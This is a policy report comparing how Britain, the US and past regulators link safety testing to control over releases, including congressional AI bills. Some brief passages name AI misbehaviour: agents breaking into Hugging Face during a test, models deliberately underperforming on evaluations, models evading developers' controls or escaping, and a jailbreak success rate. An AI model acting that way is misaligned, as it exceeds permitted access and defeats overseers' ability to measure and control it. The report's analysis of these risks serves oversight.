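The committee acknowledges that British law has limited reach, since most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China. Chinese developers in particular are publishing more open-weight models, which British businesses can adopt whether or not AISI has tested them.

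### The directors' letter

Ministers avoided committing themselves before the committee reported. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November. He told a committee of senior MPs that AISI had written to him the day before, and he published the letter that afternoon. Burnham read parts of it aloud, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes them. AISI's two directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability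 to oversee and control them". AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Burnham then set out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, should check how well developers manage those risks. Governments should try to get the most benefit from AI while preventing its dangers.

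Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report. The principles cover incident reporting and independent verification, but leave open whether Parliament will legislate, who could compel a company to provide a model, and who could stop a release. Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation that the UK would lead as president of the G20 in 2027.

The letter can't have prompted the whole change of policy, since it reached Burnham only a day before he spoke. He also credited discussions with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. Even so, few researchers can write to a prime minister about a hazard and have him read their words to MPs the next day. AISI has that influence because it works inside government and has tested the models itself.

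### Should AISI's access stay voluntary?

Supporters of the voluntary arrangement can argue that companies tell AISI more because it can't punish them. An engineer may explain a weakness to a visiting researcher but say much less to an inspector whose notes could lead to a fine. How much any loss of candour from a legal power would matter depends on how many models companies now withhold.

Suppose that companies voluntarily submit eight of ten new models, and that with full cooperation AISI finds 60% of the serious faults in each. If the faults are spread evenly across the ten models, AISI finds 48% of them. If a law brings in all ten models but makes companies more guarded, and AISI then finds only 45% of the faults in each, testing finds slightly fewer faults overall. But companies have more reason to withhold models they are worried about, so the two missing models may contain more than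 their share of the faults. If they contain half, voluntary testing finds only 30% of the total, and the compulsory system's 45% is clearly better. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

The present arrangement also has the advantage of speed. AISI can agree a new test with a company without opening a case, giving notice or defending the request in court. When models improve within months, a six-month procedure could produce accurate findings about a product the company has already replaced.

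The argument about recruitment is weaker than it looks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than private companies, and its recruitment page advertises "priority access to top models". Researchers might dislike becoming inspectors, but they would have less reason to join an institute that couldn't get the latest models. A legal guarantee of access could therefore help recruitment if another body handled enforcement.

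Voluntary access also lets companies decide for themselves what stays secret, though some secrecy is justified. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had gathered about its use of AI.

The best compromise is probably a legal power that the government holds in reserve. Companies would keep sharing models by agreement, and ministers or a regulator could demand access if one refused. The EU's AI Office followed this pattern with OpenAI and Anthropic, sending formal requests only after their voluntary answers fell short. The power might also encourage cooperation, because a company that expected a formal demand would gain little by refusing. But a British version would be weak against a company willing to leave the UK market, and useless for a model sold only in America.

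Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted testers of AI, with Inspect as a common tool, and study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. These are sensible uses of its skills, and other governments couldn't block them by holding back a model. But this work would compete for the same staff, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge, and it can't replace tests on unreleased models, which matter most when a company plans to publish the weights.

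## How does the United States link testing to control over release?

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has no more legal power over companies than AISI does. But in June 2026 the government used export controls instead of a safety law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would give such decisions a firmer legal basis.

### A testing centre without legal powers

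In November 2023, the week of the Bletchley Park summit, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would develop tests and guidance for advanced AI. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but doesn't regulate industry. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute examine major new models before and after release.

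In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). Its new mission dropped the word "safety" and stressed national security threats, including cyber attacks and biological weapons. CAISI was also to assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), but the centre has kept its initials.

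In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI could publish this finding but, unlike a regulator, could not use it to set conditions on the model's sale.

Many of the other leading laboratories followed Anthropic and OpenAI into voluntary testing in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The institute favours a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which companies would share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response. This would need no new law, but a company could still release a model after a bad result. CAISI would also remain easy to redirect, because its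 existence depends on a Commerce Department decision. A draft law described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) would have established CAISI by statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

### How testing became tied to release

The Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months before changing course. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Officials then drafted an executive order inviting companies to submit models for review 90 days before release. Trump declined to sign that version because he thought it was too regulatory, according to a reaction quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

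He signed a revised order on 2 June, which shortened the period to at most 30 days. According to Just Security, it contained two voluntary arrangements. One was a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could work together to find and repair software flaws. The other was a framework for reviewing frontier models and sharing them with the government. Thirty days could be enough to patch an urgent flaw that a new model had exposed, but it is a short time for testing whether the model would help a novice make a weapon, because laboratory studies of that question take months.

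Ten days later, before anyone had implemented the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person lives in the United States. A company can't easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Anthropic responded to the ban by withdrawing the models. They returned on 1 July, 19 days after the ban.

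Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration.

These episodes show that a government can act on a worrying model within days, without waiting for Congress. But they were not an if-then commitment, because the administration had published no threshold for either company to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the government had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired the experts it needed. PYMNTS reports that he called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve. His work for Biden means he is not a neutral judge, but the missing threshold is a real defect,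 because a developer can't build safeguards to an undisclosed standard and outside researchers can't check whether the test results justified a ban.

### Does the government now license models?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). No statute requires an AI developer to get a licence. But after June, any developer that declined a review, or released a model against the government's wishes, had reason to fear losing its foreign customers overnight. A sensible company in that position waits for approval, as it would if the law required a licence.

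The administration denies this, and the order's wording supports the denial. American Courant quotes the order's statement that nothing in it creates "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system by order without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would soon have blocked any attempt.

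Both descriptions can be right, since one is about the law and the other is about how companies behave. One drawback of this gap is that a company that "volunteers" to delay a model has no formal refusal to challenge in court. It also has little reason to complain in public about officials who will review its next model. The evidence for a settled system is still thin. It consists mainly of two episodes in June and the White House's request in September that companies hold new models back from AISI.

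Secrecy makes the dispute harder to resolve. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Information reported in November that officials were still withholding the details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). The critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* had objected in June that most laboratory staff lack the security clearances to read classified rules about their own work.

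The government has good reason to keep test questions and hacking methods classified, but it could publish who makes the decision, which kinds of capability matter and how a company can appeal. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was based on safety or favouritism. The James Madison Institute fears that any control over release will become a political tool for later administrations, and hidden criteria make such abuse easier.

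### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. That day the vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

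The accord contained four commitments but no dates. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force met the companies on 3 December to set some. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, so an intelligence official leads the follow-up and not the department that houses CAISI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

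| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team inside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing, since a journalist can ask in January who its auditor is. They are less useful as a check on safety. Companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors will also start a month before companies must have internal standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The Chinese technology site IT Home notes that the companies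 and the government have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls even if they didn't cover a hazard such as loss of control.

The accord, CAISI's tests and the 30-day preview are all voluntary. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no penalties for missed dates. A company that publicly broke its promise might face a complaint under other laws that it had deceived its customers. The only compulsory tool the government has used is export control, and no public rule connects it to the findings of the auditors or CAISI.

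### Three bills in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" when she pressed for her own bill in September (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). By early December Congress had three major proposals to replace it. According to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

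| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
| Who sets safety standards | Developers, since there are no binding federal standards | Commerce regulator, through its approval of models | The government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
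| Who can stop a model | The government can block a dangerous one | Nobody can release a model without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Does the government test models itself? | It relies on the independent organisations | It relies on the independent organisations | Yes |
| What a finding can change | Whether the government blocks the model | Whether the model gets approval | Approval of the model, and the limits its developer must obey |

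The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan published in June. They introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill with four cosponsors on 23 July, seven weeks later, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. According to Capitol Releases, the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that supports the bill, says officials could suspend a model's development or deployment.

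The July version defined a frontier model by the same training compute threshold as California, 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It could therefore miss the same highly capable models as California's law. The bill's heavier duties depended on a developer's spending on AI over the previous 36 months. Spending is a more reliable measure of who should face those duties, because a company that needs less computing power for each model may still spend billions on research. But it identifies rich developers rather than dangerous models, so it could miss a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

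Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the informal practice of June into law by requiring approval before release. This would reverse the burden of proof, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does, though the regulator would presumably accept good test results and not demand proof of complete safety. The main gain over the present arrangement is that a company could find out what it had to show and challenge an unlawful refusal. The main risk is that a regulator with too few staff would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

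The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, joins testing and regulation most closely. Government evaluators inside the companies would test a model both before the developer's own staff used it and before the public did. The earlier test matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model, so a check just before sale would have come too late. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

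### Who would do the testing?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requiring models to pass a government assessment before release is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It also questions the assumption that private assessors should do the testing. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

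Some invented numbers suggest that the government could manage the testing. If five developers each released six models a year, and a team needed four weeks to test each one, the work would take 120 team-weeks, which three teams could complete in a year. But companies use many more versions internally than they sell, so testing before internal use, as the SAFE draft requires, could multiply the work several times. A practical version would need a rule for deciding which internal models differ enough to need a new test.

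Private organisations have advantages too, because several can compete to develop better tests and they can pay higher salaries than the civil service. But they may depend on the developers for income. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, the regulator would review other people's findings more than produce its own, so it would need at least a few scientists who can tell a weak test from a strong one.

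Some members of Congress also want CAISI to do more research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct it to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors without people, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

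### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE draft is the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could also apply to developers' inputs, such as computing power. CAISI could also require specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

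Neither kind of bound is easy to set. Suppose a law limits computing power, and let a developer's effective compute be

E = C × A,

where C is the computing power it uses and A is the efficiency of its algorithms relative to a starting year. If the law lets C double each year and A triples, as in the illustration that Anthropic's safety policy uses, E grows sixfold. To hold E to a doubling, the regulator would have to make the developer cut C by a third. Officials would therefore need regular estimates of A.

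A limit on capabilities avoids that problem but needs a reliable way to measure them. A model that already scores 98% on a test can improve a great deal with little change in its score. A model that deliberately underperforms would seem to be developing more slowly than it is. CAISI would probably have to combine several tests and replace them often, so its research would affect how strict the rule was from one year to the next. In this respect, the SAFE draft links research to regulation more directly than the other two bills do. It also makes the researchers' choices unusually important commercially, since a new test could change how fast a company is allowed to develop its next model.

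Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after the act was signed. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. That delay is at least twice as long as open models take to catch up with the frontier, by AISI's estimate. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem.

An agency needs time to hire staff and write standards, but some duties could start sooner. Companies could begin reporting incidents within weeks, and the reports would help CAISI write better standards. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but for the first 18 months might have to do so without settled standards, much as officials acted in June. Unlike in June, Congress would have authorised the power and set conditions on its use.

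Possibly none of the three will survive in its present form. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Only the SAFE draft currently has a Republican backer. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

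### Should a federal law replace state laws?

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. A Senate draft reported in September also included an override of state AI laws, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but believed that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

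Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, instead prefers a single federal statute that would replace the states' rules. The case for this is stronger for control over release than for disclosure. A company can send similar incident reports to three states, but it would struggle to release a model in Nevada and withhold it in California. If each state had its own approval process, the slowest could delay release nationwide. However, the argument depends on Congress passing rules at least as good as those it removed. If Congress overrode state reporting duties and replaced them with little, researchers and officials would lose evidence they are only beginning to collect.

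Londono was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who had published a framework in the autumn. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles to guide both new laws and executive action. They cover "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", so Cantwell addresses future and present harms together. Such principles can help a committee agree on a law's purpose, but someone still has to turn them into duties with deadlines and penalties.

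A coalition of advocacy groups was more specific in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. The groups demanded, at a minimum, that the government rather than the companies set binding safety standards, that independent auditing be compulsory, and that federal law leave states free to go further. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, so groups with quite different worries about AI supported the same text.

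All three bills meet the demand on state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the demand on standards because it contains no binding federal ones. The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting all three demands, though its evaluators would work for the government, making them independent of the companies but not of politicians. The letter gives no standard for acceptable risk, so a regulator that met the coalition's demands would still have to decide when to refuse a release.

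### Anthropic's draft bill

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

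Under a bill drafted by Anthropic, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test companies and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. Commerce could then ask a judge to block the release (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

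The proposals clearly link test results to legal consequences, and involving a judge would protect companies from unexplained bans like the one Anthropic itself faced in June. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Neely, a consultant, agrees that a test a court can enforce is more useful than voluntary principles, but he warns that companies drafting their own rules tend to set standards they can meet.

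In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second point depends partly on whether Commerce would keep the export powers it used in June. If Commerce kept them, the draft would give it another way to act. If a court order became the only way, officials would need enough evidence to persuade a judge before they could do what they did in June without a court order.

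The word "imminent" is the draft's most serious weakness for long-term hazards, because their timing is uncertain by definition. If an evaluator found a one-in-ten chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon within three years, a judge could still reasonably decide that the danger wasn't imminent. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger safeguards while still unsure of the danger. A ban burdens a company more than extra safeguards do, so requiring more evidence for a ban is fair. The draft would be better if it also let the government order lesser measures, such as extra safeguards or a restricted release, when evaluators couldn't rule out a catastrophe but couldn't show that one was near.

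## Should researchers and regulators be kept apart?

The bills before Congress differ on whether the body that can block a model should also test it. Governments faced similar choices over genetic engineering, nuclear power, chemicals and food, so there is some evidence about which arrangements work.

### The arguments on each side

A regulator with its own scientists can judge what a company tells it, rather than taking the company's word or hiring a consultant who may hope to work for the company next. Legal powers help the scientists too, because an official who can demand a model's weights doesn't need the company's consent. Findings also reach rules faster when they don't have to pass from one organisation to another, as when the EU's scientific panel helped write the AI Office's formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. And inspectors who repeatedly fail to prove a breach can tell the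 scientists which test is missing.

One argument for separation is that people may tell less to a body that can punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes and near misses, but many distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976 and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually escapes a penalty. The scheme is good evidence for keeping one channel of information away from enforcers, but weaker evidence for moving all research elsewhere, since the FAA kept its inspectors and airlines still had to report accidents.

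An agency may also shade its findings to suit its policy. It has reason to find a product safe if it has just approved it, or to find danger if it has promised tough rules. If a regulator publishes a speculative scenario, such as one in which an AI agent escapes, companies and courts may take it for an official estimate, whereas readers would treat it as a scenario if it came from a university. A rule based on the regulator's scenario will also look better supported than it is.

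Many of these worries are about separating tasks more than separating organisations. A single agency can have one team estimate a risk and publish the estimate before another team decides what to do. A government that sets up a separate institute may still mix the tasks, for example by asking the institute whether a risk is "acceptable", which is a question about values. The precedents differ in which tasks they separated and in whether the same body also promoted the technology.

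| Precedent | Who assessed the hazard | Who made the rules | Who promoted the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1975 | Scientists whom the National Institutes of Health funded or consulted | National Institutes of Health | National Institutes of Health |
| US nuclear power, until 1975 | Atomic Energy Commission | Atomic Energy Commission | Atomic Energy Commission |
| US nuclear power, since 1975 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with government laboratories | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A separate energy agency |
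| US chemicals | Environmental Protection Agency | Environmental Protection Agency | Mainly industry |
| EU food | European Food Safety Authority | European Commission and member states | Mainly industry |
| Social effects of nanotechnology | University centres | No regulator attached | National Nanotechnology Initiative |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to prepare guidelines. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. NIH issued guidelines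 in June 1976 that set four levels of physical containment and banned the most worrying experiments.

NIH was in an awkward position because it paid for the research it was restricting. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, didn't want it to become a regulator. NIH could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke the guidelines but had no power over private companies, which followed them voluntarily.

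The arrangement made it easy to revise the rules as evidence came in. In one test, scientists in NIH's most secure type of laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely if ever became infected. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s. No known outbreak has come from the organisms they covered, which suggests that the guidelines were strict enough, though not that they needed to be so strict.

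NIH was less successful at overseeing experiments outside the laboratory. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a field trial it had approved, in which researchers planned to spray altered bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost, because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. As a medical funder, it had little expertise in that subject. Two years later the government divided biotechnology products among three regulators according to how the products would be used.

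Researchers don't necessarily confide in a body like NIH just because it funds research and isn't a conventional regulator. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH asked researchers running similar trials for their records. They had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, although NIH's guidelines required prompt reporting.

Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. The narrower agenda helped the participants agree within days, but it also meant biologists had decided which hazards to consider. NIH's advisory committee later added more members from outside the field.

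### Nuclear power

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. In the mid-1960s scientists working for it estimated that a severe accident might kill up to 45,000 people. The AEC decided not to publish the study, which came out only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue.

The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled the budget for safety research. In small-scale tests in Idaho, emergency cooling water failed to reach the model reactor's core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some government scientists said they doubted the AEC's safety criteria. Among the precedents, this is the clearest case of an agency shading its evidence, and the AEC did so to protect an industry it was promoting.

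Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It moved development to a new energy agency, now part of the Department of Energy, and licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office so that it wouldn't have to rely on promoters or reactor companies for evidence. Congress therefore separated regulation from promotion but kept researchers and regulators together, although the split is sometimes cited as a reason to separate those two.

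The research office did influence the rules. It paid for experiments in Idaho in which engineers drained the coolant from a small working reactor. These and other tests showed that the official calculations overstated how hot the fuel would get. The NRC therefore loosened its rule in 1988, about ten years after the first such test on a working core, and let companies use more realistic calculations.

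But the NRC didn't always act on its own evidence. The Reactor Safety Study, which it published in 1975, estimated the probability of many chains of failure and found that small leaks and human error added more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. In March 1979 a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the NRC had not warned other operators.

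The same study shows how research can lend false authority. Its summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary two months before the accident. Here speculative numbers made a technology look safer, so the worry about false authority applies to reassuring research as well as alarming research.

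### Chemicals and food

US chemical companies complained in the late 1970s that agencies exaggerated the risk of cancer to justify rules they already wanted. Some proposed moving all risk assessment into a separate scientific body. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 a committee of the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book for its cover.

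The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Scientists first ask whether a substance can cause harm, then how the harm varies with the dose, and then how much of the substance people are exposed to. Finally, they combine the answers into a description of the risk, including its uncertainty. Risk management comes afterwards, when officials weigh that risk against costs, law and public values.

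The second step shows why the two can't be entirely separate. Suppose that a daily dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gives tumours to an extra 10% of rats, and people take in 0.005 milligrams per kilogram. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the extra risk to a person is

0.1 × (0.005 / 50) = 0.00001,

or ten extra cancers among a million people. If the substance is harmless below some threshold dose, there may be none. The rat study can't settle which assumption is right, because detecting an effect that small would take far too many rats. Whoever chooses the assumption largely determines whether there will be a rule.

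Moving the scientists to a separate organization wouldn't remove that choice, and the committee recommended against it. It wanted agencies to agree on standard assumptions in advance, write up each assessment separately from the decision, and have outside scientists review the assessment in public. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted much of this, which let critics see which part of a decision rested on data. One drawback was delay. The EPA published a draft reassessment of formaldehyde in 2010 and didn't finish it until 2024. In 2009, a later National Research Council committee said that assessors and decision-makers should talk more at the start, so that the scientists would study the options officials were considering.

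The EU went further after the crisis over "mad cow disease". In 1996 the British government acknowledged a probable link between infected cattle and a fatal human illness. A European Parliament inquiry then accused the European Commission of putting the beef market ahead of public health. In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks, while the Commission and member states continued to decide what to do about them.

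EFSA's separation from regulators makes political disagreement easier to see. When EFSA finds that a genetically modified crop is as safe as its conventional counterpart, a government that still opposes the crop has to give other reasons or dispute the science openly. But the separation didn't make EFSA independent of industry, because it relies heavily on studies that applicants pay for and submit. In 2015 it concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency had called it a probable carcinogen. The two agencies had asked somewhat different questions and weighed different studies, and some of the studies EFSA used weren't public.

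In 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had to disclose safety studies supplied by companies. A law passed that year requires companies to notify EFSA when they commission a study, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. It also lets the European Commission order studies to check disputed evidence. An AI regulator that relies on developers' own tests faces the same problem and could use the same remedies.

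### Genomics and nanotechnology

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set aside 3% to 5% of its US budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions. Researchers warned that employers and insurers might use genetic tests against people before this was common, but no agency had the job of turning their findings into rules. Congress first considered a bill in 1995 and passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008.

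Congress asked for similar research on nanotechnology in 2003. Two years later the National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University under the political scientist David Guston, who developed the theory of "anticipatory governance". He defines it as a capacity, spread widely through society, to manage new technologies while people can still manage them. It has three main parts:

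- foresight, in which people work through several plausible futures without betting on one;
- engagement, in which members of the public discuss a technology before it is in wide use;
- integration, in which social scientists work alongside the engineers and scientists developing it.

Guston's theory partly answers Nordmann's complaint that speculation makes an imagined future seem inevitable, because the foresight it describes isn't meant to predict. Guston compares it to exercise, which makes people stronger even if they don't know what they will have to lift. By this standard, a government can benefit from a scenario that never happens if planning for it taught staff whom to call and which powers they lacked.

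The centre tried all three. In 2008 it brought together about 70 citizens at six sites to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities. One of its researchers, Erik Fisher, placed social scientists in laboratories to ask scientists about their decisions as they made them. Fisher found that some scientists then changed their work, including how they handled safety. These changes depended on scientists who were willing to listen. Because the centre had no regulator attached, it could help careful laboratories improve but had no way to change careless ones.

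Because no regulator was involved, participants could also explore unlikely futures without worrying that a scenario about brain implants would become the basis for a ban. This freedom is most useful while researchers are still working out what the hazards are.

### The International AI Safety Report

International AI bodies keep assessment further from rule-making than the EPA or the NRC does. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed one body to establish facts and advise governments on risk, and other institutions to prevent an arms race and manage disruption. Two international bodies now do some of this fact-finding.

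The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*. After the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the government's page on the report (2024). An interim version followed in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Bengio and colleagues say that more than 30 writers shared full discretion over the content of the second, published in February 2026. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a consolidated draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers used the comments where they saw fit, so governments could criticise the text but not veto it.

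The writers make no specific policy recommendations, but in practice the line between assessment and advice is thin. IISD, a think tank that follows international policy, summarised the 2026 edition as recommending that developers combine several layers of safeguards. Explaining which safeguards work is still assessment, but a reader who learns that any single one can fail will probably take that as advice to combine them.

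The report depends on the British government more than its international panel suggests. AISI provides the secretariat together with Mila, a Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, and the Crown owns the copyright. AISI's own findings are also part of the evidence that the writers have to weigh. The writers' control over content is a reasonable safeguard, but a permanent international host would be a better one. The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers.

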